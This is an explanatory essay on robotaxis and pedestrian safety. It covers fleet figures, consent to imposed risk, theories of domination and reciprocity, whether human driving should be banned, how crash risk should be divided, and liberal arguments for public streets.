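# Driverless cars on public streets: pedestrians, consent to risk and public policy

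## Who is at risk from driverless cars, and who agreed to it

A driverless car drives itself using software, with nobody at the wheel. Companies now run these privately owned cars as taxis among pedestrians and cyclists on public city streets, mostly in the United States, China and the Middle East. People outside the cars carry part of the risk. Governments have to decide how safe the cars must be for those people and how much say to give them.

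Suppose a car run by Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is taking a woman home from work in San Francisco, and it turns at a junction as a man steps off the kerb. The woman runs some risk of a crash, but she has a seat belt, airbags and a steel frame to protect her. She agreed to that risk when she accepted the company's terms on her phone, and she could have taken the bus instead. Waymo gets the fare and a record of the drive that its engineers can learn from. It risks losing money, permits and reputation, and it accepted the conditions that came with those permits. The man gets no direct benefit from the trip, though he may be safer if the software drives more carefully than the person who would otherwise be at the wheel, which is the companies' main argument. He risks injury or death without having been asked, and he can avoid that risk only by staying off the street.

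The car a pedestrian meets often has no passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from filings of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state, that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles. Some of the empty miles serve a rider by leading to a pick-up, but for close to half the distance the car can hurt only people outside it.

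### How the cars drive, and where

An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. A car that steers itself along a motorway while its owner watches the road is not an AV, whatever its maker calls it. An AV is driverless when it runs with no human driver or safety driver on board, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

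Most of these cars sense the street with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Software combines the readings, checks them against a stored map to fix the car's position, and identifies surrounding objects such as a van, a cyclist or a man at the kerb. It then predicts what each of them may do over the next few seconds, estimating, for example, how likely the man is to stay where he is or step out. Finally, it chooses a path and a speed that make progress while keeping the chance of a collision low. The cycle repeats many times a second.

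A pedestrian's safety depends on every step of this. If the sensors miss him, the software can't predict his movements. If the software mistakes him for a signpost, it will predict that he stays put. Even a correct prediction won't protect him if the planner leaves too small a gap. The steps have also begun to merge. According to 虎嗅's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry, "end-to-end" models have become common, in which one large neural network learns most of the process of turning sensor readings into driving decisions. The Chinese operator Pony.ai writes in its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), that its software first learns basic driving skills, then improves by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, in simulated traffic. Merging the steps probably makes it harder for an outsider to work out which one went wrong.

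The word "driverless" also leaves out the people who work in the background. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California that quarter, about four times for every hundred rides, by Hubbard's count. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the cars are highly automated and that a good deal of human work goes on behind them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) includes his point alongside the company's safety figures.

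Each service's cars may drive themselves only on certain roads, at certain speeds and hours, and in certain weather. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, can become stricter. Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 American areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

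More often, the service area grows. In late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). People who live inside the new boundary face the risk from then on, whether or not they ever open the app.

### How many there are

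Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. In October 2026 it had roughly 4,000 cars in 15 cities and was giving half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The following month it recalled its entire fleet, then 4,488 cars, to correct how they behave at closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Tesla is far behind, with 319 Cybercabs registered in Texas in early October.

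In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its operating area in Guangzhou alone covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, nearly nine times the size of San Francisco. Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅's *小马智行* (2026). Baidu lists 30 cities worldwide for its service, Apollo Go, but these range from road tests to full driverless service, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). Baidu stopped taking commercial orders in Wuhan, long its showcase, after many of its cars stalled there at the end of March, and service has resumed in only parts of the city.

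Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together have about 9,000 vehicles. The market research firm Berg Insight estimated that there were 6,500 robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025 and forecast 1.53 million by 2036 (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Ten-year market forecasts deserve little trust, but Waymo's reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 is more credible because it is only about a year away and the company has just borrowed $5 billion to expand. The fleets are still tiny beside the number of human-driven cars, but they are concentrated in a few cities, where a pedestrian may meet several in one walk.

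### Occupants and non-occupants

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2019) is an early paper about the people outside the cars. A revised version appeared in a journal under the same title in 2020. The paper uses "non-occupants" for everyone near an AV while it operates, including pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and people in other cars. People who walk, cycle or use a wheelchair have the least protection, and most of the policy argument concerns them. The paper opens with the case of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road.

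Borenstein and colleagues complain that companies promising safety rarely say whose safety they mean. The paper's example is a 2016 remark by Christoph von Hugo, then in charge of driver assistance at Mercedes-Benz, about a crash in which the car could save only one person for certain: "Save the one in the car." The reasoning was that a car has more data about its passengers than about strangers in the road. Borenstein and colleagues reply that this uses a gap in the data to justify favouring customers. It could also lead a manufacturer to keep improving the safety of the people inside, which is easy to measure, and neglect everyone else.

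One executive's remark is weak evidence of how any company designs its cars, and so far the results from the largest fleet suggest the opposite. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than comparable human drivers have, and 82% fewer injury crashes overall. But unless regulators ask for separate figures on people outside the cars, companies still have less reason to protect those people than to protect passengers, who pay and can switch to another company.

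The complaint is also about who has to adapt. In 2018 the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng advised people near AVs to "Please be lawful and please be considerate." The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the cars were supposed to end traffic deaths, and now apparently would do so only if everyone else changed their behaviour. Borenstein and colleagues side with Brooks. They accept that all road users owe each other some care, but they object to developers making pedestrians mainly responsible for their own safety.

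Their best illustration is the proposal that cyclists and pedestrians should carry electronic beacons to help AVs find them. Beacons might correct for cameras that detect some skin tones less well than others, but people would forget them, arrive from cities where nobody uses them, or decline to have their movements tracked. If designers came to rely on the signal, anyone without a beacon would be in more danger than before. Warning sounds from the cars have similar problems, because a street full of them would be confusing and deaf pedestrians would not hear them.

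The paper's most quoted charge is that a large experiment is under way on public roads "without anything close to informed consent" from the people of the cities concerned. Part of this holds up well, because people on the street are living alongside an unfinished technology. Reimer makes a related point about Waymo, that its software and vehicles change constantly, so some of the miles in its statistics were driven by earlier versions of its cars.

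"Informed consent" is the weaker part. In medicine, each patient may refuse treatment. Streets could not work that way, because a single refusal would stop all traffic, including human drivers. Pedestrians were never asked about human drivers either. Borenstein and colleagues seem to want something more practicable, since they also object that the public had too little opportunity for input, and in the 2020 version they call for ethical analysis before deployment. The demand for public input falls on governments, which have partly met it. California's utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, and the company's reported territory there grew from five counties to 18. It remains unclear whether a state commission can agree on behalf of the people who live on a particular street.

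Borenstein and colleagues favor automated public transport. They argue that if safety is the companies' first priority, buses, minibuses and light rail deserve at least as much attention as private cars. They draw on the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, who argued in 2017 that better public transit may be the more cost-effective use of the technology. Automated trains have carried passengers safely since the 1980s. Public transport would also put fewer vehicles on the road and is easier to control centrally, which should make it easier to protect the people around it.

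Some parts of this argument now look stronger than others. The trains ran on their own tracks, where almost nobody crosses, so their record is a poor guide to an automated bus in mixed traffic. Central control also separates the two options less clearly now, because one company runs each robotaxi fleet and can update every car in it. But the numbers argument looks stronger than it did in 2019. A service whose cars drive nearly half their miles empty puts more traffic past pedestrians for each passenger it carries, while a well-used bus puts less. The paper doesn't estimate the casualties from either choice, so it supports making the comparison but doesn't settle it.

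### What a pedestrian can claim

That paper mixes several grievances that are easier to understand separately. Pedestrians can claim a right to safety, meaning that the cars should not injure them or make walking more dangerous than it was. They can claim a say in whether the cars come to their street, and on what terms. They can also claim continued free use of the street, to cross it or stop and talk in it, without wearing a beacon or learning to move in ways that software can easily predict.

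A city could keep pedestrians safe, leave them free to use the street, or give them a say in the decision, and still fail on the other two. If it fenced off every pavement and allowed crossing only at signals, the cars might never hit anyone, but people on foot would lose much of the street. If residents voted, after a fair debate, to admit a fleet that turned out to be dangerous, they would have had a say but would still be unsafe. If a state imposed careful cars that gave way to pedestrians on a city whose council had voted against them, nobody would get hurt or have to change how they walk, but the state would have overridden the council.

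The claim to free use of the street is the easiest one to miss, because breaches of it leave no casualties. Waymo's cars stalled in large numbers and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco, and again during Independence Day celebrations. The cars that stopped in Wuhan were a similar case. Crash rates would not include these stoppages unless someone ran into a stopped car.

Federal, state and city governments share authority over driverless cars in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, such as the two reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). States license the cars' operation, and cities manage most of the streets.

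The available evidence bears unequally on the claims to safety, to free use of the street and to a say in the decision. Crash statistics and investigations of single crashes mainly concern safety. Experiments on whether sensors detect people also concern safety, while those that observe people crossing in front of the cars bear on free use too, because they can record who hangs back. The richest sources on free use are the history of how motor cars took over the street a century ago and the political philosophy of public space, which also covers who should decide. Arguments about imposing risk without consent bear on both safety and the say in the decision. Surveys and public consultations can show what people want, but answering a questionnaire gives them far less say than a vote. Law bears on all three claims, since a statute can set how safe the cars must be, name the body that admits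 them, and make it an offence to cross the road in the wrong place.

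## Philosophical arguments about imposing risk without consent

The objection that pedestrians never consented to the risks of driverless cars is hard to turn into a workable rule. Requiring everyone's consent would stop all traffic, but if consent didn't matter, a city could accept almost any danger to pedestrians as long as enough other people benefited. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the common-sense view between these extremes, that we may impose some risks on a person only with her consent and others without it. It is hard to say what separates the two kinds of risk.

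In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) calls reasoning "aggregative" if it ranks principles at least partly by their total expected benefits and costs to everyone affected. Philosophers who want to limit such reasoning often turn to contractualism, which asks what principles each person could reasonably accept. Contractualism is meant to stop small benefits to many people from justifying a serious risk to one. Fried doubts that it can do this for ordinary risky activities without forbidding most of them.

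### How Hansson and Thomson state the problem

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others unless something overrides that right. Driving, building and cooking all put other people at risk, so the right must often be overridden, and Hansson calls the question of what may override it the exemption problem. According to *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022), his answer is that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. A pedestrian probably does gain from a road system that brings her food and ambulances. On this view, a robotaxi service would also have to leave her better off, and gains to its passengers would not count towards that. Much depends on how large a system one considers, because traffic as a whole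 may benefit her while the robotaxis in it do not.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also objects to the usual way of measuring risk, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, because experts may get the probability wrong. He could reasonably refuse to let someone point a revolver at his head and pull the trigger, even if he had checked it and concluded that it was empty. For a layperson, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the danger. Residents are in much the same position when a company tells them how rarely its cars will crash, at least until the cars have a long record.

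The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson approached the problem through cases in which nobody gets hurt. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) describes the best known, in which a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeper and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The sleeper never finds out. The man has clearly wronged him without harming him, and the natural explanation is that people have a right against the risk itself. But if that right covered every risk, anyone who makes toast would violate the neighbours' rights, because toasters occasionally start fires. Limiting the right to risks above some threshold would avoid this problem, but Smith describes two cases in which a threshold gives the wrong answer.

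Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet pulling the trigger for fun still seems monstrous. The other case, which Smith takes from McCarthy, is closer to traffic. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance. Under a threshold between those figures, he may use the river but not the pond, although using the river carries a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody. A robotaxi fleet resembles the river case, because no single pedestrian runs much risk from it in a year, but over enough miles its cars will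 almost certainly hit someone.

McCarthy replies that every imposed risk infringes a right, however slightly, and that a good enough reason makes the infringement permissible, as when someone takes another person's medicine to save a life. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since wanting toast would be enough to outweigh one. The fact that the Russian roulette player intends the risk and the toast-maker doesn't is not much help. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper only because a third party has promised him a slice of toast doesn't want to endanger anyone, and he is hardly better than a man who does it for fun. If neither the size of a risk nor the intention behind it can distinguish the cases, it makes sense to look at the relationship between the person who imposes the risk and the person who bears it.

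### Control, expectations, autonomy and options

Maheshwari and Nyholm compare four answers of this kind. In the simplest, Aaron James holds that people have a basic interest in avoiding risk in certain areas of their lives, above all when they can't control their exposure, and that others respect this interest by giving them a suitable chance to control it. A resident has some control if they can take a quieter route to the shops, but very little if their only way to the bus stop crosses the robotaxis' route.

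Rahul Kumar bases his account on what people may legitimately expect of each other. A drunk driver who speeds past a pedestrian and misses has still wronged her, because she may expect drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits. Careful drivers meet this expectation and so do not wrong her. But the account does not settle how safe AVs must be. Pedestrians might be entitled to cars as safe as an average driver, a careful one, or the best software on the market, and something else, perhaps the law, has to choose among these.

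John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone damages her autonomy, which requires enough worthwhile options to choose from. He compares it to laying a trap on her path: even if she misses it, she has lost a safe way home. Whoever imposes the risk also claims an authority over her life that belongs to her. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that the powerful often have this authority rather than merely presuming it. A company with a state permit does have it, and that may be part of what is wrong.

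Oberdiek's account also covers dangers that nobody has measured yet. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he judges risk by the evidence rather than by outcomes, and holds that people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act. This suits a new technology, because nobody knows a fleet's crash rate until it has driven a long way. On this view, a run of safe miles would not excuse a company that had skipped the testing. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives a similar example, in which an engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced before a heavy load, although it has an even chance of collapse. If only outcomes mattered, he would have acted rightly whenever the bridge held, and nobody could use that rule to decide beforehand what to do.

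Maria Paola Ferretti's account is based on options rather than authority. She thinks a risk wrongs someone by shrinking the set of things that person can combine. A mother may still be able to cycle to work or let her son play outside, but perhaps she can no longer safely do both. This is the easiest of the four accounts for a city to use, since planners could at least try to estimate the lost options. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that counting lost options captures only the result of one person taking control of another's safety, and leaves out the taking of control itself, which James, Kumar and Oberdiek were all trying to express.

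### Domination and the Chandler protests

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving test cars, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One of them, a Mr O'Polka, told a newspaper that a car had nearly hit his ten-year-old son. He said the cars might need real-world experience, but he did not want to be their "real-world mistake". His wife said the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test" (a public trial of an unfinished product). Maheshwari and Nyholm base their own account on this case and on one in which American employers sent office cleaners, without warning, into rooms that people with Covid had used.

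Some philosophical arguments about imposing risk without consent draw on republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living exponent, Philip Pettit, holds that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her choices. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets him do as he likes and may never stop, but he could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave is not free. Pettit calls this condition domination. One test is whether the powerful party can interfere at will, meaning whenever it pleases, without some independent circumstance that justifies it. The other is whether it can interfere with impunity, meaning that it faces no significant penalty and need not justify itself to the people affected or to anyone else.

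Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the companies in Arizona met both tests. The companies had moved their trials there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules. State officials and the companies made the decision, and no law required either to consult the people who would share the streets with the cars. The technical and legal detail made it hard for outsiders to object usefully. Residents' safety therefore depended on choices they could neither make nor contest, which makes a risk dominating on this account.

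On this view, a company could dominate people without ever hurting them, because what matters is what it could do. The O'Polkas' complaint would therefore hold even if the cars had an excellent safety record. People who depend on someone else's goodwill also change their habits. They keep a constant lookout, travel by taxi or stay at home, much as a slave learns to humour his master. This makes Andrew Ng's advice that people should be lawful and considerate around the cars look worse. Compensation would not solve the problem, because residents who received it would be just as dependent. Maheshwari and Nyholm want people at risk to take part in the decision and have a way to challenge it afterwards, backed by institutions that can check the company, but they do not specify what the process would look like.

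The tests apply less clearly to today's companies than to those in Arizona. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, so the company was not acting with impunity. But state officials imposed that check, and the people who live along the cars' routes had no direct part in it. A republican has to decide whether electing the government that appoints such officials gives residents enough control, and Maheshwari and Nyholm do not discuss what would be enough.

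Maheshwari and Nyholm answer several objections. The most damaging is that their account condemns too much, since people who play frisbee in a park or drive to work also endanger others at their own discretion. They reply that domination is always a reason against imposing a risk, but that benefits can outweigh it, as they do with frisbee and ordinary driving. Robotaxi companies can use the same argument, because the benefit they claim is fewer injured pedestrians. A better reply would use the paper's distinction between domination among equals and domination among unequals. Two drivers hold the same power over each other, whereas Google was exposing Mr O'Polka to a risk that he could not impose on it in return.

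Another objection is that the account covers too few cases. Pettit's theory can't explain why smoking in a small flat with one's children wrongs them, because it concerns how adults should treat each other. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this and say that risks can be wrong for more than one reason. The limitation matters more than they acknowledge, since the person the car nearly hit in Chandler was ten years old. His father can complain of domination, but the boy's own complaint has to rest on something else, presumably a duty of care.

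They also consider the objection that the domination comes first and the risk is only a symptom of it, and reply that a new risk can deepen the domination or extend it into another part of life. The objection is fair in the case of the cleaners, whose employers already had power over them. It barely applies in Chandler, because most residents probably had no dealings with the company until its cars appeared.

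### Reciprocity of risk

In a 1972 article in the Harvard Law Review, the American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that people should recover damages for an injury when the risk that caused it was greater in degree and different in kind from any they imposed in return. If an aeroplane falls on a house, the aeroplane's owner should pay, however careful the pilot was, because people in houses do not endanger pilots. If two aeroplanes collide in flight, each exposed the other to the same danger, so either side should be liable only for carelessness. Fletcher treated motoring like the second case, as an activity whose participants impose the same kind of risk on one another.

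Motorists plausibly impose similar risks on one another, but motorists and pedestrians do not. A two-tonne car can kill a pedestrian, who poses almost no threat to the people inside it. Many adults are both drivers and pedestrians over a lifetime, which makes the risks somewhat more even. But children don't drive, and neither do many disabled people or people who can't afford a car.

Robotaxis make the relation between pedestrians and those who put them at risk more lopsided. A pedestrian can become a passenger but not an operator. A human driver shares the danger by sitting in the car, and may go to prison. Menon and Alexander point out in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that when software drives, nearly all the responsibility for moment-to-moment decisions may pass to a developer who is not personally exposed to the results. When the car is empty, no passenger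 shares the danger either.

Fletcher's theory is about who should pay after an accident, so it supports making robotaxi operators compensate injured pedestrians without proof of carelessness, but it doesn't show that the cars must stay off the road. Human-driven cars also fail Fletcher's test of reciprocal risk, because they endanger pedestrians more than pedestrians endanger drivers.

### Whether human driving needs the defence

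In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), Sparrow and Howard use the consent argument against human drivers. They write that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed. The public tolerates the danger of driving because it seems necessary for getting around, but resents unnecessary danger, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. Once software endangers third parties less than human drivers do, the extra danger of human driving is no longer necessary, and the human driver becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". The law should then forbid people to drive, they conclude. Until that point, they think it unethical to sell driverless cars. They expect the change to come through the courts, perhaps when someone sues a driver for switching off a safer system just before a crash.

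Bhargava and Berkey develop the argument more fully in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They assume that AVs are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and impose less risk on others. They then apply the principle that if two means to an end are equally available and about equally effective and costly, but one is significantly more dangerous to other people, you must use the safer one. They think a slightly stronger version, which also requires people to accept a modest extra cost, best explains why drunk driving is wrong. On their assumptions, sober people who insist on driving would violate it too.

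Public transport poses an obvious difficulty for this argument, because for many people it is already the safer way to travel. Bhargava and Berkey answer that its timetables, crowds and delays often make it less effective or more than a modest burden. They also consider losing the pleasure of driving a modest burden, and note that enthusiasts could still use race tracks. They oppose an immediate ban on driving because many people could not afford to replace their cars. They suggest that governments could begin with tax credits for AVs, extra taxes on ordinary cars and schemes to buy back old ones. Once the four conditions hold, they argue, governments would be justified in stopping the sale of new human-driven cars.

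Those conditions are a long way off for most people. Bhargava and Berkey mean a car that needs no human attention at all, whereas a robotaxi runs only inside its service area. Robotaxis also drive without passengers. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles were empty, so its fleet covered about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. Its cars would therefore have to be roughly half as dangerous per mile before riding in one endangered other people less than driving oneself. The reductions Waymo reports are much larger than that.

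The philosopher William Ratoff defends letting people drive themselves. He reads John Stuart Mill's harm principle as allowing the state to forbid an act only if it violates someone's rights. He grants that people have a right against unnecessary risk, and that driving oneself will become an unnecessary risk, but he thinks the right covers only significant risks. On his view, someone who jogs on the pavement when she has a treadmill at home doesn't wrong pedestrians by creating a small, unnecessary risk of knocking them down.

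Ratoff argues that driving is more like jogging than like drunk driving by comparing two choices. Someone who goes for a drive for fun instead of staying at home imposes the full risk of the drive on others. Someone who drives when they could take an AV adds only the difference between that risk and the smaller risk of making the same trip in the AV. So if driving for fun violates nobody's rights, neither does refusing the AV.

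The arithmetic is correct, and it weakens the comparison with drink. If alcohol made a driver four times as likely to hit someone, it would add 3X to a sober driver's risk of X, while refusing the AV can never add more than X, however good the software gets. But Bhargava and Berkey do not need the two increases to be equal. They would count even a 5 or 10% greater risk as significant when it falls on a large population. They also accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already, whereas Ratoff finds it obviously innocent.

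The dispute depends on that judgement, and the river case counts against Ratoff's side of it. Any one drive is very unlikely to kill, but by the figures he cites, 32,675 people died on American roads in 2014, about one death for every 93 million miles driven. His position on what the state may enforce is stronger, because he argues only against a ban and accepts that people may have a moral duty to choose the safer car.

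### Who should bear the risk that remains

Safer cars will still crash, and their designers will have some influence over who gets hurt, mostly through how the cars behave in ordinary driving. Menon and Alexander describe a driverless car travelling between a small car and a truck. It keeps closer to the small car, because hitting that would be safer for its own passengers. Another driverless car keeps closer to the truck, to protect the people in the small car. How much room to leave a cyclist is the same sort of decision. A crash rate for the whole fleet would not show which policy a company had chosen, so Menon and Alexander want developers to disclose the policy to both passengers and pedestrians.

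Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, proposes that designers should spread the risks of the road equally among everyone traffic might harm, unless there is a compelling reason not to. He thinks there may be a compelling reason to give pedestrians and cyclists a smaller share, because they impose little or no risk on others. People who ride in vehicles choose a dangerous means of travel for their own benefit and should, where possible, bear more of the danger. It might therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several passengers. He admits he does not defend this at length, and it fits poorly with his view that reducing total harm comes before equality.

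Surveyed buyers prefer cars that put their occupants first, which makes impartial cars harder to sell. Berkey argues that companies should respond by explaining how much safer an impartial car would still be for its occupants. In his view, no company may be the first to sell a car that systematically favours its occupants, but once one has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow. Because this rule lapses as soon as one company breaks it, it would give pedestrians little protection unless a government enforced it.

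Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of self-defence. Suppose Jerry's well-kept self-driving car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. It can either hit her or go into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry isn't to blame, but he chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine when he had alternatives, and he could foresee that this might endanger someone. Janey did nothing risky, so Kauppinen thinks it fair that more of the harm should fall on Jerry. A human driver may perhaps be allowed to save herself, but a programmer has no special tie to either person and so must by default direct more of the risk to the user. Since Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the software could choose by a weighted lottery.

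Jerry's case applies less well to a robotaxi passenger, who neither owns nor maintains the car and may have taken it because the last bus had gone. The company chose to create the risk and earns money from it, but it can only be made to pay and cannot be injured.

The same principle can also count against people on foot. Kauppinen imagines three partygoers who race over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver must not swerve into a man on the pavement to save them, because they are responsible for the danger. She may swerve to save three marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent into traffic, because they are not responsible. To follow the principle, software would have to tell these groups apart in an instant. Engineers have become much better at predicting where people will step, but those predictions do not establish whether people are to blame for being there. Kauppinen treats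 this weakness as a reason to limit self-driving cars in places where they mix heavily with people.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In a town where people do all the driving, crashes injure 70 occupants and 30 non-occupants a year. After a fleet of AVs replaces the cars and covers the same miles, crashes injure 20 occupants and 35 non-occupants a year. The last two rows of the table divide the new total differently.

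| Invented case | Occupants injured | Non-occupants injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| AV fleet | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Same total, equal cuts for both groups | 47.5 | 7.5 | 55 |
| Same total, equal numbers in both groups | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55 |

The fleet easily passes the aggregate safety test, which allows AVs once they lower total casualties, because 45 fewer people get hurt. It fails a test that protects each group separately, because injuries to non-occupants have risen by a sixth. Non-occupants' share of all injuries has also gone from 30% to nearly 64%. The last two rows follow two policies that Menon and Alexander describe, fairness in improvement and fairness in outcome. Either would satisfy both tests with the same total number of injuries. Engineers may not be able to achieve this, since a change that protects pedestrians may cause more injuries to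 occupants than it prevents.

Sparrow and Howard's test, lower risk to third parties, can go wrong here too, because third parties include people in other cars. Suppose 30 of the original 70 injured occupants were in a car that did not cause the crash, but only 5 of the later 20 were. Injuries to third parties have then fallen from 60 to 40, so by this test human drivers look like drunk robots, although more pedestrians are getting hurt than before.

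A defender of the fleet could answer that occupants and non-occupants are mostly the same people at different times of day. If everyone in the town walked and rode in the same proportions, each person's yearly risk would fall by 45%, and each would have good reason to accept the change. But for people who walk everywhere, the risk would rise by a sixth. Imposing that risk on them would also fail Hansson's condition, unless they gained something else from the fleet. A city would need to know how many such people it had, which it could not learn from casualty totals.

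By the standard of reciprocity, traffic was already unfair to pedestrians, and driverless cars make it more unfair because they remove most of the danger to riders while increasing the danger to pedestrians. Under Fletcher's rule, the operator would pay for all 35 injuries, which might lead it to design more cautious cars if paying cost it more than slowing them down.

Whether the fleet dominates anyone depends on more than the injury figures. If a state agency admitted it without consulting the town, and the company could change its software and routes as it liked, residents would have a complaint of domination even if injuries to non-occupants had dropped to 10. Their complaint would be much weaker if they had seen the separate figures, voted for a two-year trial and kept the power to end it. Five more people on foot would still be injured each year, though, and some of them might be children,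 who had no vote.

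## Liberal ideas of public space and citizenship

The vote in that example presupposes that the townspeople may decide what happens in their streets. Liberal philosophers have asked the more basic question of why a free society needs streets that no private owner controls. On their accounts, pedestrians have claims that don't depend on how often cars hit them. Most of this work concerns property, homelessness or ordinary traffic, so it needs some adapting to apply to robotaxis.

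### Why roads have to be public

Arthur Ripstein, a Canadian philosopher of law, starts his argument for public roads in *Force and Freedom* (2009) from Immanuel Kant's idea of independence. Kant held that everyone has a right to be independent of other people's choices, as far as everyone else can have the same independence. This means that you alone decide what to do with your own body and belongings, not that you get what you want.

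*Ripstein's Channeling of Kantian Ideals* (2023), a post on a course blog, points out that if private owners held every plot in a country, with no gaps in between, people would need their neighbours' permission for almost any movement. Suppose Anna and Ben live a mile apart and want to do business or get married. Anna can't leave home without crossing her neighbour's land, and he may refuse for a bad reason or for none. He would then control whether two willing people could have anything to do with each other, even though an owner who decides what happens on his own plot seems to take nothing from anyone else.

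Ripstein thinks nobody should have that power. *The bounds of our liberties in public space* (2016), another course post, quotes his view that outsiders should not decide "whether one person can enter into voluntary arrangements with another". A kind neighbour wouldn't solve the problem, because Anna would still depend on his goodwill, which is the objection about domination again. Ripstein concludes that people can rightfully own land only if public roads provide "a path from every piece of privately held land to every other". Anyone who owned those roads privately would have the neighbour's power over everybody, so the state has to keep them open. On this argument, a government must provide public roads because without them it could not rightfully enforce anyone's property in land.

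Kyla Ebels-Duggan, another philosopher who works on Kant, objects that the neighbour hasn't forbidden Anna to see Ben. He has only declined to lend his land, much as a shopper who buys the last carton of milk doesn't wrong the next customer who wanted it. Anna can still deal with the people next door. One answer is that citizens who govern themselves must be able to meet and discuss the laws, and to reach food and schools, whatever one thinks about Anna and Ben. This answer is stronger, but it requires more than a strip of tarmac, because people must be able to use the route.

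A street that people could safely cross only while carrying an electronic beacon would no longer be open to all as of right. The same principle counts against one version of the ban on human driving that Sparrow and Howard want. If only a few companies could run cars, a company that closed a woman's account would have some power over whom she could visit. A government that banned human driving would therefore need to require the companies to carry everyone.

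In *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (1991), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the truism that everything people do has to be done somewhere. Nobody is free to do a thing unless there is a place where they are free to do it. In a private place, the owner decides who may be there. Waldron calls places such as streets and parks common property, which the state holds partly so that anyone may use them without asking. A homeless person can be thrown out of any private place. If investors bought every street, as some libertarians have proposed, he would be trespassing wherever he stood and would not be free to do anything.

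Waldron was more worried about regulation than about the sale of streets. Legislators who have homes decide that subways are for commuting and parks are for recreation, and that people should sleep, wash and cook at home. These rules leave the streets in public ownership and take little from people with homes, but they take from homeless people the only places they had to do those things.

Waldron's argument does not apply directly to robotaxis, because they don't force anyone off the street. It would apply if a city banned standing at certain junctions because the software kept mistaking people there for pedestrians about to cross. Most residents would hardly notice such a rule, but a man who spent his days on one of those corners would have to leave.

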